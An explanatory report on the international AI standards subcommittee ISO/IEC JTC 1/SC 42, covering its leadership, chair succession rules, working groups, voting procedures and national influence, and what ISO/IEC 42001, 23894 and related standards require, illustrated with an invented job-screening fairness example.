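# ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42: who leads the international AI standards committee, and what its standards do

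## The committee, its secretariat and its chair

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence. Its parent organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are based in Geneva and publish technical standards, which are agreed documents on how to define, build, test or manage something. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. Information technology concerns both, so they run a joint committee for it, called Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1). SC 42 is the JTC 1 subcommittee for AI.

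ISO and IEC each have one member per country, a national body such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom or SAC for China. Some countries are represented by different bodies in ISO and IEC. Under the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for this work, such a country still has one delegation and one vote in JTC 1 and its subcommittees. Companies, universities and ministries have no vote of their own and take part mainly through the experts a national body appoints.

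A national body can join SC 42 as a P-member, which takes part and must vote, or as an O-member, which observes, receives the documents and may comment. A P-member gets a reminder if it fails to vote on a main ballot, or if it skips two meetings in a row and has no expert in the work. If it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. Every national body in ISO and IEC, whether or not it has joined SC 42, may vote on the two late drafts of a standard, the enquiry draft and the final draft.

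ISO and IEC standards are voluntary. They gain force when a customer writes them into a contract or a legislator refers to them (an open question under the EU AI Act). The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also gives international standards a special status.

### How SC 42 began

JTC 1 created SC 42 at its 32nd plenary, or full meeting, in Vladivostok in 2017. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), Resolution 12 established the subcommittee and appointed its chair, Wael William Diab of the United States. The decision still needed approval from the two technical management boards that oversee committee work for ISO and IEC. The boards took up the proposal that November. ISO became the administrator, and Heather Benko of ANSI became committee manager.

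SC 42 answered the ISO board's comments at its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) highlights one resolution from that meeting, which added societal concerns to the programme of work. IEC needed no further step, because its original approval had already covered them. The boards completed the ratification in May 2018, so some accounts date SC 42 to 2017, as ISO does, and others to 2018. Also in May 2018, JTC 1 moved its big data work to SC 42 and closed the working group responsible for it.

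JTC 1 gave SC 42 two tasks, which are to be the centre of JTC 1's own work on AI standards and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that apply AI in their fields, such as health informatics or industrial control. The second task explains much of how SC 42 has grown. By September 2025 it had more than 85 liaisons, which are formal links with other committees and outside organisations. The outside partners ISO lists include the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO and Consumers International.

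Membership has risen quickly. ANSI's interview with Diab, *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), gives a count of 52 national bodies in December 2022. The 2025 business plan lists 75 (49 P-members and 26 O-members), with more than 800 individual experts. About a third of the member countries are developing nations. Attendance at plenaries has grown much less. Up to 250 people joined the virtual meetings of 2022, and about 250 now attend, half in the room and half online.

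### ANSI and the committee manager

ISO and IEC committees have no staff of their own. One national body volunteers to run a committee's administration and becomes its secretariat. For a subcommittee, the parent committee assigns the secretariat, provided that the national body participates actively and has the resources. If two national bodies want the same secretariat, the technical management boards now choose between them. Under the previous JTC 1 rules, which ISO/IEC (2024) published as a JTC 1 Supplement, JTC 1 always made that choice itself.

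ANSI is the secretariat of both SC 42 and JTC 1. Lisa Rajchel is the committee manager of JTC 1, and Heather Benko has been the committee manager of SC 42 since it was founded. ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology* lists Benko as an associate director of the institute.

Much of a committee manager's work is the paperwork that moves a standard along. The secretariat prepares and circulates drafts, collects comments on them, draws up the agenda, posts decisions within 48 hours of a meeting and circulates the minutes within four weeks. It helps to settle priorities and target dates. It also advises the chair, the convenors (who lead the working groups) and the project leaders on procedure, and is responsible for proposing cancellation when a project runs badly late or seems to lack support. Benko has also worked with some experienced editors to design training modules for the people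 who draft SC 42's standards.

ANSI has two roles, which the rules try to keep separate. As the US national body, it votes on behalf of the United States. As secretariat, it must act, like the chair, in a "purely international capacity", without a national position. The Directives also make the secretariat and the chair jointly responsible for managing the committee. A chair must leave after nine years, but the secretariat has no term limit. ANSI may keep the role until it gives 12 months' notice or until JTC 1's P-members vote, by simple majority, to reallocate it for persistent failure to do the job. The secretariat is therefore likely to have a longer institutional memory than the chair.

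### The chair's post

The rules for the chair have changed in form, but not much in substance. Until this autumn, SC 42 worked under the common Directives as modified by the JTC 1 Supplement. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced in its newsletter that a single edition would replace the ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements from 5 October 2026.

Under clause 1.8 of the new edition, the secretariat, which for SC 42 is ANSI, nominates the chair. The parent committee, JTC 1, must then approve the nomination by two thirds of the P-members voting, not counting abstentions. For example, if only the 25 P-members that attended JTC 1's plenary in May 2026 voted, a candidate would need 17 votes, and nine countries could block the appointment. SC 42's 49 P-members do not elect their own chair, and a country active in SC 42 has no vote unless it is also a P-member of JTC 1.

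The first term may last up to six years and an extension up to three. Each extension needs a new two-thirds vote, and nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. The old Supplement had the same limits, but it required two thirds "of the P-members of the technical committee", with no mention of voting. On a literal reading, that is harder to meet, because members who did not vote would count against the candidate.

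The chair may not also serve as a national delegate in the committee, and has no vote, even to break a tie. When a vote is tied, the members resume discussion. The chair may speak at JTC 1 meetings but not vote there either. The chair's influence is over process. The chair runs SC 42's meetings with a view to agreement on drafts, makes sure everyone present understands the views and decisions, and guides the committee manager. The chair also takes "appropriate decisions" on drafts at the committee stage, when SC 42's own members comment, and at the enquiry stage, when all national bodies vote, and is responsible for carrying out the committee's strategic plan.

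The committee may appoint one or more vice-chairs, again by a two-thirds vote. A vice-chair must have real duties but cannot take over the chair's, and is not guaranteed to become the next chair.

### Wael William Diab

Diab has been the only chair of SC 42. JTC 1 named him in the resolution that created the committee, and its list of officers gives ANSI as his national body. The list does not include officers' employers.

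By its own count, SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025, eight of them in the preceding year, and had 61 more projects under way. In 2023 ISO gave the committee its LDE Award, a prize for leadership, and Diab marked the occasion with an op-ed calling for a positive AI mindset. In 2025 he designed the template that the working groups use for their yearly planning.

His main idea is called the "ecosystem approach", and the business plan, which the chair of SC 42 prepares, describes it most fully. According to the plan, demands on AI now come from regulators, social scientists, economists and the industries that use the technology, as well as from engineers, and they come early, while the technology is still changing. Standards that covered only algorithms would miss most of these demands, so SC 42 looks at how people will use a system, gathers the business, regulatory, policy and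 ethical expectations that apply, and tries to turn these into technical requirements. It publishes the results as "horizontal" standards, which apply across sectors, and leaves other committees to build standards for medicine, finance or machinery on top of them.

Explainability is one example. An engineer cannot directly test a wish that people should be able to understand an AI system's output. In September 2025 SC 42 published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, that starts from the explainability objectives of different groups, including policymakers and end users, and describes methods that can serve each objective. The committee sees standards as a link between regulation and engineering, or "glue" in the words of its business plan. But a catalogue of methods does not settle how much explanation a law should demand.

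The same plan presents AI as a change for the better in how people live and work, and cites a forecast by the market research firm IDC that worldwide spending on AI will reach $632 billion by 2028. In September 2025, SC 42 published a technical report on "beneficial AI", ISO/IEC TR 21221, which describes the economic, social, cultural and other benefits of AI systems as their stakeholders perceive them. Two months earlier, it had also published a report on the environmental effects of AI systems, covering carbon, pollution and waste.

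SC 42 says its standards make AI adoption both faster and more responsible. The evidence in the plan consists of counts of publications, projects, members, liaisons and LinkedIn followers. These counts are good evidence that many organisations want to take part, which is useful for a body that depends on consensus, but they do not measure whether any company adopted AI faster or more safely because of a standard.

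SC 42 tries to include every interested party, which makes for a large committee with a long list of projects. The plan says that one challenge in the previous year was balancing new work against finishing it well. Others were overlapping demands on participants, the need to bring in more consumer and societal voices, and how the agreements on joint work with the European standards bodies apply. To deal with the overload, the leadership surveyed the national bodies about their "pain points" and set up a group on best practice for new proposals. The plan lists most of these challenges as "resolved", but says a page later that they may persist as the committee grows. The later statement seems more accurate, given 17 new projects in a single year against eight publications.

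### The end of the term and the succession

ISO lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027. An earlier copy of the page listed him until the end of 2024, so his term has since been extended by three years.

Whether the chair's tenure fits the nine-year limit depends on when the count begins, and ISO's page gives only the end date. From the start of 2019 to the end of 2027 is exactly nine years, which would match a full six years plus a full three-year extension. Counting from the ratification in May 2018 gives about nine years and seven months, and counting from Vladivostok gives more than ten years. But the extra months don't show that the limit was broken, because ISO does not necessarily count from the day of appointment. In ISO's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), committee chairs' terms run in whole calendar years, and one chair appointed by the board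 in January 2026 has a term of 2025–2027.

The boards can also waive the nine-year limit. In January 2025 the ISO board allowed the chair of ISO/TC 268, the committee on sustainable cities, to serve a tenth year, but the decision applies only to that committee (ISO, 2025). Without a similar waiver, Diab's term cannot be extended past 2027 by any of the counts above, and ANSI will have to find another chair.

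Twelve months before a chair's term ends, the head office asks the secretariat whether it will nominate a new candidate or propose an extension. ANSI, which holds SC 42's secretariat, is due to receive this request at the end of December 2026. If it has no candidate, it may open a 12-week call for nominations, in which applicants submit a CV and a short statement of motivation. The 2026 Directives added both the request and the call, which were not in the old Supplement's section on chairs.

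The new text also encourages secretariats to consider a candidate from a P-member other than their own. This is only advice, so ANSI can still nominate another American who meets the general selection criteria for committee leaders, and JTC 1's members can only accept or reject the nominee. But other countries can cite the advice if they think the United States has held both the chair and the secretariat of SC 42 for long enough.

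ANSI may nominate the next chair up to a year before Diab's term ends. If JTC 1 approves the candidate early, that person becomes chair-elect and can learn the job alongside Diab before taking over in January 2028. At its May 2026 meeting, JTC 1 named chairs-elect for two other subcommittees, Anupam Agrawal for SC 7 (software and systems engineering) and Makoto Murata for SC 34 (document description), both to take the chair in 2027. JTC 1's summary of the meeting, *4 – 8 May 2026, São Paulo, Brazil* (2026), lists no appointment for SC 42, as expected this long before the term ends. If JTC 1 follows the same timing for SC 42, it would name a chair-elect around spring 2027.

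By then JTC 1 will have a new chair. Laura Lindsay, whom ANSI nominated, has been chair-elect during 2026 and takes over from Phil Wennblom for 2027–2029. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *10-14 November 2025, Chengdu, China* (2025) records that JTC 1 chose her at its November 2025 plenary. The ISO board confirmed the appointment on 7 January 2026. As chair, she will preside without a vote when JTC 1 decides on Diab's successor, while the United States will vote like every other P-member.

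## The working groups and the people who lead them

Working groups of experts write SC 42's standards, and the committee's members vote on them. In September 2025 the committee had five working groups of its own and six joint working groups, each shared with another committee. A convenor leads each group, and in a joint group the partner committee may appoint a second one. The table below follows the list of officers in SC 42's business plan, dated 22 September 2025.

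| Group | Subject | Convenor for SC 42 | Partner committee and its convenor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | Marta Janczarski, Ireland (NSAI) | – |
| WG 2 | Data | David Boyd, United States (ANSI) | – |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | David Filip, Ireland (NSAI) | – |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | Nobuhiro Hosokawa, Japan (JISC) | – |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | Ning Sun, China (SAC) | – |
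| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | Adam Leon Smith, United Kingdom (BSI) | SC 7, software engineering: Stuart Reid, United Kingdom (BSI) |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics | Shusaku Tsumoto, Japan (JISC) | ISO/TC 215: none listed |
| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Riccardo Mariani, Italy (UNI) | IEC SC 65A: none listed |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | Lauriane Aufrant, France (AFNOR) | ISO/TC 37: Avashlin Moodley, South Africa (SABS) |
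| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | Martina Paul, Switzerland (SNV) | ISO CASCO: Graeme Drake, Australia (SA) |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | Aditya Mohan, Ireland (NSAI) | ISO/TC 68: Jim Northey, United States (ANSI) |

JWG 1 is missing because SC 42 closed it in April 2022, after it had finished its standard on the governance of AI.

Officer lists online may show older names. ISO/IEC JTC 1's web page on SC 42 has a table from November 2024 that still lists Paul Cotton of Canada for WG 1 and Fumihiro Maruyama of Japan for WG 4, who led their groups from the start until the end of 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), from a meeting in Versailles, record that Janczarski and Hosokawa were appointed to replace them, and that Filip and Smith were also appointed, all for 2025–2027. These four terms were therefore not up for renewal at the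 2026 plenaries, and they end at the same time as the chair's. The names for the other groups are from September 2025.

WG 1 handles the general standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. WG 2 produced a series on data quality, and WG 3 covers bias and explainability. WG 4 collects examples of AI in use, more than 185 in its 2024 edition, and looks for gaps that a new standard could fill. WG 5 works on measuring performance and on efficient training. Its plans for five or more years ahead include a "potential AGI related topic" (artificial general intelligence).

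The joint groups work on AI in fields where another committee already has the expertise. JWG 4, for example, is writing a three-part specification on AI in safety functions. SC 42 administers all six groups, so it prepares their drafts and maintains the finished documents. But both parent committees must agree on a draft before it goes to the wider vote.

### What convenors and editors decide

SC 42's members choose the convenors but not the chair. Under ISO/IEC's 2026 Directives, the committee manager must hold a call for candidates lasting at least six weeks before a convenor's term ends. A national body or liaison organisation must confirm each candidate. If there is more than one candidate, or if the committee rejects the only one, the P-members vote and the candidate with the most votes wins. A term lasts up to three years, and there is no limit on the number of terms.

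In practice the convenor posts rarely change country. WG 2's regular convenors have both been American (Wo Chang, then Boyd), WG 4's both Japanese, and WG 5's both Chinese (Tangli Liu, then Sun). Hosokawa and Sun were secretaries of their groups before they took over. WG 3 has had only one convenor, Filip. Only WG 1's post has changed country, from Canada to Ireland. No country has a right to a post, because the Directives make the committee responsible for changes of convenor. But a secretary who already knows the work is an obvious successor, and often comes from the same national body as the outgoing convenor.

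A working group operates by consensus and can only make recommendations, which the convenor takes to the full committee. At Versailles, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) proposed a liaison with the ISO committee on graphical symbols and a ballot on a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. SC 42 approved both on the last day, although Germany and the United Kingdom objected to the template proposal.

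Convenors' smaller powers include inviting a guest expert to up to two meetings, reporting experts who have stopped taking part, and suggesting that a draft skip the committee stage, though the chair decides that. SC 42 has limited their control of the timetable. Its *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) require the convenor to give national bodies at least four weeks to respond if an issue needs their answer and the meeting resolving comments on a draft has not considered it.

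Each project also has a project leader, who manages the work until publication, and often a project editor, who is responsible for the text. The same person can do both jobs. An editor must follow the group's instructions and so cannot settle a disputed point alone, but writes the wording that the discussion starts from. Convenors, project leaders and editors must set aside their national positions, as the chair must.

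### From proposal to publication

An idea may spend up to two years as a preliminary item, while a group studies whether it is worth a project. After that, the 2026 Directives set out these steps for an International Standard:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | P-members vote for 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot | Two thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those in favour must nominate experts |
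| Preparatory | The working group writes a draft | Consensus in the group |
| Committee | SC 42's members comment for 8 to 16 weeks, more than once if needed | Consensus of the P-members, as judged by the chair |
| Enquiry | All national bodies in ISO and IEC may vote, for 12 weeks | Two thirds of the P-members voting in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national bodies may vote on the final draft, for 6 weeks | The same two tests as at enquiry |
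| Publication | The head office corrects errors and publishes | No further vote |

Abstentions never count. A vote against a proposal counts only if the country gives a justification, and a vote against a later draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication.

The double test makes a standard easier to block late than early. If all 49 P-members voted and nobody else did, it would take 17 votes against to stop the project at the proposal stage, but only 13 at the enquiry stage, because 13 is more than a quarter of 49.

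The committee stage leaves the most to judgement. Consensus here means general agreement without "sustained opposition" on important points from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair and the committee manager decide whether an objection reaches that level. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but failing to do so doesn't necessarily block the draft. Two P-members can force a meeting if they disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a draft forward, and any party with a sustained objection can appeal. When consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members may settle the matter.

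Projects must also reach the approval stage within 36 months, or the head office cancels them. An International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The rule could hurt SC 42, which gave five projects more time at the Versailles plenary alone.

A Technical Specification has a shorter approval process and suits subjects that are still developing. The committee stage is optional, there is no enquiry vote, and two thirds of the P-members voting can approve publication.

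### Resolution 360: a proposal on generative AI

One decision at Versailles shows how these steps work when members disagree. WG 4 had studied examples of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and concluded that users lacked guidance on measuring output quality. ISO's *Guidance for Output Data Quality of Generative AI Application*, the draft proposal form, says this gap can lead to harmful content, privacy violations, biased results and fabricated answers. WG 4, then led by Maruyama, made the proposal, with Shrikant Bhat of India as the proposed project leader.

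On 11 October 2024, SC 42 asked its committee manager, in Resolution 360, to open a 12-week ballot on the proposal. The resolution passed over objections from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, with Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg and Switzerland abstaining. It also moved the future project to WG 2, the data group led by David Boyd of the United States, from WG 4, which the draft form had named. SC 42 made this decision under the rules in force before October 2026.

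Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP 25590* (2024), an entry on a website that tracks standards, dates the start of the ballot to 11 November 2024. The proposal must have passed, because the business plan of September 2025 lists output data quality for generative AI among the committee's new areas of work. Progress has been slow. The schedule in the form had a committee draft due by mid-January 2026 and publication on 15 December 2026. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI 25590* (2026), a record from Serbia's national body, shows the project still at the first step of the preparatory stage on 3 February 2026.

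The United States holds both the chair and the secretariat, but it could not stop the proposal even with three allies. It objected to four ballots at Versailles and lost each time, once as the only objector. Heather Benko, ANSI's committee manager, then had to launch ballots that the US delegation had opposed. The same thing had happened in Seoul six months earlier, when the United States alone objected to a second ballot on "lightweight" AI systems, which run on limited computing resources.

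So the chair's country has no veto over new work. It could still have quieter forms of influence, because the chair and the secretariat check that a proposal is ready, may add recommendations to the form before members vote, and later judge whether there is consensus on a draft. A record of objections cannot show how much influence a country has at those points.

The votes at Versailles also followed a regional pattern. SC 42 sent six proposals to ballot there, all with a proposed editor from Asia: three from India and one each from China, Japan and South Korea. Every objection to them came from Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom or the United States. The resolutions give no reasons for the objections, which could reflect Western resistance to Asian proposals but would also fit a worry about workload. The United Kingdom, which objected most often, also opposed extra time for two existing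 projects with German and Canadian editors. A Japanese-led proposal on teamwork between people and machines met no objection.

### National and commercial influence

European national bodies supplied 7 of the 11 convenors on SC 42's side in September 2025. Japan had two, and China and the United States had one each. Ireland's national body, NSAI, supplied three of the seven Europeans, far more than the country's size would suggest. According to NSAI's *Annual Report 2024*, Irish experts also held the secretariat of WG 3 and a project editor's post for ISO/IEC 42001. NSAI's AI standards group had 46 members, more than any of its other information technology groups. A small country can evidently gain considerable influence in SC 42 by finding people willing to do the work.

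Editors' posts have gone to a wider range of countries. At Versailles, SC 42 renewed 27 appointments of project editors. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, South Korea had three, and Canada, China, India and the United States had two each. Australia, Austria, France and Sweden had one each. Some projects bring together editors from rival countries. In Seoul, the committee backed Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as joint editors of a proposed standard on measuring AI performance.

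Against these figures, China's own count looks high. The country's market regulator says in Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (24 November 2026) that China has led the development of 29 foundational standards and coordinated work on 49 more for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. The regulator does not define "led". In ISO and IEC, the word could mean that a country proposed a project, provided its leader or editor, or convened the group that wrote it. These give a country different degrees of control, but none lets it decide the text alone.

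The Chinese count also covers more than SC 42. The foundational standards include work on human-computer interaction and security, and JTC 1 has separate subcommittees for user interfaces and information security. The regulator does not separate published standards from those still in development, either. The 29 therefore cannot be treated as a share of SC 42's output, though they show how much China values being seen to lead.

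Singapore had no convenor in the 2025 list, but it has gained influence by proposing a document. Two government agencies, IMDA and Enterprise Singapore, present ISO/IEC 42119-8 as the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). They announced it on 20 April 2026, as SC 42 opened its 17th plenary in Singapore. The project was already well under way. The ballot on the proposal had closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* (2025), and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a project page from the German national body, dates the start of work in JWG 2 to 12 September 2025.

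The document is meant to cover systems that take a written prompt and return text, such as chatbots. It deals with benchmarking, which scores answers against criteria set in advance, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which reproduces the proposal, says that testing methods are fragmented, so results are hard to compare. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and excludes others, such as poisoning the training data. It also sets no figures, such as a minimum number of prompts, so two companies could follow it and still test with very different rigour. ISO lists the project as a Technical Specification, so it does not need the worldwide enquiry vote.

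The work builds on testing tools that Singapore had already developed, including its AI Verify toolkit. If the specification keeps much of that approach, companies used to Singapore's methods will have less to change. This is a common reason for countries to propose their own practices, but other members can still rewrite the draft.

Commercial influence is harder to trace, because SC 42's lists of officers and editors give their countries but not their employers. An exception is the form behind Resolution 360, which gives Bhat's address at ABB, an engineering company. This does not suggest anything improper, since the committee depends on people who know the technology and whose employers will give them time for the work. But convenors are to set aside a national position under the Directives, and the clause on this does not mention an employer's position. A table of national bodies could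 therefore look well balanced even if a few large companies employed many of the people in it.

### Who takes part

The committee's figures are a better measure of how many countries belong than of how actively they participate. Membership grew by about 15% in the year to September 2025, and some observers became participating members (P-members). Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the April 2026 plenary, so perhaps half of the 75 member countries were to be represented. The business plan gives a total number of experts but does not break it down by country or employer.

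Voting figures can also overstate involvement, because a national body may vote on a draft that its experts have not studied. NSAI says that its experts take an active part in ballots, but it has a default voting policy to make sure it meets its obligations as a member.

SC 42 tries to widen participation through outreach. Its plan lists work with national bodies, a project proposed by the OECD and a first work plan with the World Economic Forum. At the Singapore plenary, the hosts and ANSI organised training for South-East Asian countries, and ISO ran a workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from 15 countries. Training can help newcomers follow the work, but a country also needs experts with the time to attend meetings, often for years.

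SC 42's members include many developing countries, but none of its 11 convenors in 2025 came from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia. Avashlin Moodley of South Africa helped to lead JWG 5, but on behalf of the partner committee. Project work has been more open to people from these regions. Indian editors were proposed at Versailles, and in Seoul SC 42 appointed Barbara Ritah Atim of Uganda to edit a report on how people and machines work together.

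## What the main standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's central standard, applies to organisations rather than to AI systems. As a management system standard, it sets rules for how a company or public body makes, records and checks its decisions about AI. It does not require a model to reach a set level of accuracy or pass a safety test. ISO/IEC 23894 covers one part of the same work, managing risk, and offers only advice. Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 23894.

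### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

India adopted the standard unchanged in July 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) contains its text. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services with AI in them. After three introductory clauses, the requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10:

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
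|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, who has a stake in its AI and what the management system will cover |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria and objectives, plan how to assess risks and impacts, choose controls |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent people and documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans, and repeat the assessments at intervals and when significant changes come up |
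| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct faults and deal with their causes |

ISO uses the same clause numbers and headings in its other management system standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already follows one of these can add AI to its existing system.

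The organisation decides what its management system covers, and may include only some of its departments or products. The main requirements for what it must do within that scope are in clause 6. The organisation first sets criteria for which risks it will accept. It then assesses each risk by its possible consequences for the organisation, individuals and society, and by its likelihood where that makes sense. It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first.

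A separate impact assessment covers only effects on individuals, groups and societies, and must include foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The organisation must take the results into account in its risk assessment. Otherwise, a company could rate a harm as minor because it would cost the company little, even if it were serious for the people affected.

Controls are measures that change a risk or keep it at its current level. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine headings, a count that Mohandas also gives in a blog post for the group Women in CyberSecurity. The largest heading has nine controls and covers the life cycle of an AI system, from its specification to the logs it keeps in use. Resources and data have five controls each. Impact assessment and information for outsiders have four each, and policies, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers have three each.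 The remaining two controls cover internal roles and a process for reporting concerns.

None of the 38 controls is compulsory for every organisation. The organisation decides which controls it needs, then checks them against Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed any necessary ones. It can also add its own. It must write a statement of applicability that lists the necessary controls and justifies what it included and excluded. It may exclude a control if, for example, its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. Designated managers must then approve the plan for treating the risks and accept whatever risk remains. Annex B has guidance on implementing each control, but an organisation doesn't have to justify departing from it.

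StackAware gives an example of these choices in an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance. The company applied all the Annex A controls and still had to decide how to handle the risks of using OpenAI's models. It reduced the risk of leaking sensitive information by opting out of model training wherever possible. It passed some of the risk of copyright lawsuits to OpenAI, which had promised to cover certain losses, and accepted another risk it considered marginal. Another company could have chosen differently and still met the standard.

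The organisation must also run internal audits to test whether the management system meets both its own rules and the standard's, and whether people follow the system in practice. An auditor may be an employee or an outsider, but the process must be impartial. If an audit finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, the organisation must correct it, deal with the consequences and look for the cause. It must also check for similar failures elsewhere and later review whether the correction worked.

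### From advisory group to publication

SC 42 set up an advisory group on an AI management system standard at its Tokyo plenary in October 2019. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42 approved a justification study, which makes the case for a new standard of this type, in April 2020. It approved the project plan that October and gave the work to WG 1. Two years later it classed the project as a horizontal (cross-sector) standard.

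National bodies could vote on the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) from 6 October to 1 December 2023. ISO/IEC published the 51-page standard on 18 December, a little over three years after the project plan.

SC 42 also reappointed several editors in October 2020, including Peter Deussen for ISO/IEC 23894 and Wei Wei for ISO/IEC 22989, both from Germany. The list of reappointed editors includes none for ISO/IEC 42001, which was then a new project. An Irish expert held an editor's post for 42001, but NSAI does not name them.

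The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have adopted both 42001 and 23894 without changes. CEN approved 42001 on 13 March 2026 (ISO/IEC 2023, European edition), and national bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption alone does not make either document a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act.

### ISO/IEC 23894 on managing risk

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is the older of the two. It probably originated in a German proposal on risk assessment, which SC 42 discussed at its second plenary in October 2018. SC 42 set up a liaison with ISO's risk management committee at the same meeting.

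The document adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines on risk management, to AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition, has the same clause structure as ISO 31000 and adds AI guidance only where necessary, so readers need both documents. The AI version adds nothing to three of the general principles, including the principle that risk management should be part of all an organisation's activities.

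It does add to the principle of involving stakeholders. Because AI can have far-reaching effects, organisations should talk with varied internal and external groups, both to explain harms and benefits and to learn from their views. They should also expect an AI system to bring in new stakeholders.

The rest of the document has two main parts. One covers the framework, including leadership, responsibilities and resources. The other covers the risk process, in which an organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, treats them, and monitors and records the results. One annex lists common objectives, another lists sources of risk, and a third matches the process to the stages of an AI system's life.

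In ISO 31000, risk means any deviation from an organisation's objectives, so it can be good or bad. Some safety standards use the word only for possible harm. A note in 23894 covers the confusion this difference can cause, and 42001 also allows for positive risks. A company's risk register under either standard may therefore mix missed business opportunities with threats to people's rights.

An auditor cannot certify anyone to ISO/IEC 23894, because it contains only recommendations, not requirements. TrustThink's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of AI standards, lists it as not certifiable. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it for guidance on risk management, but only in notes, so a company could get a 42001 certificate without following 23894.

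### The supporting standards

ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines the terms that the other standards use. Both 42001 and 23894 depend on it, so a dispute over what counts as an AI system under either would start from its definitions. The draft had five competing definitions of artificial intelligence until WG 1 replaced them with one in 2019. In 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make the published standard free of charge.

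ISO/IEC 42005 explains how to carry out the impact assessment that 42001 requires. It came out on 28 May 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) and contains guidance only. It covers when to do an assessment, who should be responsible and how to set thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses. The ISO/IEC (2025) preview lists separate annexes on using it with 42001 and with 23894, and an assessment template. The law firm CMS, in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, points to the standard's advice on triage, which helps an organisation decide which systems need a full assessment.

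ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies that audit AI management systems. It adds no duties for the companies they audit. SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a ballot in late 2022, and its business plan lists 42006 among the documents published in the year to September 2025. The plan also mentions a guide to implementing 42001 that SC 42 has added to its work.

### An example: screening job applications

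Suppose a firm uses an AI tool to choose which job applicants to interview. In this invented example, the tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A (30%) and 180 of 1,000 from group B (18%). Group B's selection rate is therefore 60% of group A's.

A 42001 certificate would not cover the tool if the firm left recruitment outside the scope of its management system. If recruitment is within scope, the firm must assess the tool's possible effects on applicants. Annex B suggests looking at fairness and at effects on people's life opportunities. The firm must then compare the risk with its own criteria.

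Suppose the firm's criteria require the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. Group B's rate would have to be at least 24%, or 240 people, so the tool has selected 60 too few. The risk is unacceptable under the firm's own criteria, and the firm has to treat it. A second firm with the same tool and results has set its limit at 50%, so it can accept the 60% ratio and keep using the tool unchanged.

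ISO/IEC 42001 allows both limits, and doesn't require either firm to measure fairness as a ratio. An auditor can ask the second firm how it chose 50% and whether it considered the effects on applicants, but the standard contains no figure the auditor could use to overrule it. Discrimination law may impose a stricter limit. That limit would come from the law, though the standard does require the firm's AI policy to include a commitment to meet the requirements that apply to it.

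The first firm now has to choose a treatment. Annex B offers several relevant ideas:

- adjust the data and the model until performance and fairness are acceptable for this use
- have people review the tool's output, with authority to override it
- consider whether an automated decision is appropriate here at all
- require the supplier to correct the tool, if the firm bought it from someone else

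The firm may choose a different measure, but it must justify its choice of controls in the statement of applicability, get managers to accept the remaining risk, carry out the plan and check that it worked. If retraining the tool brought the rates to 29% for group A and 24% for group B, the ratio would be about 83%, which would meet the firm's own limit.

The original gap may not be a nonconformity if the firm found it through planned monitoring and is dealing with it, because the management system is then working as it should. But if the firm's procedures required a check of selection rates before launch and nobody did one, the firm has broken its own rules. It would then have to find out why, and whether it had skipped the same check for other tools.

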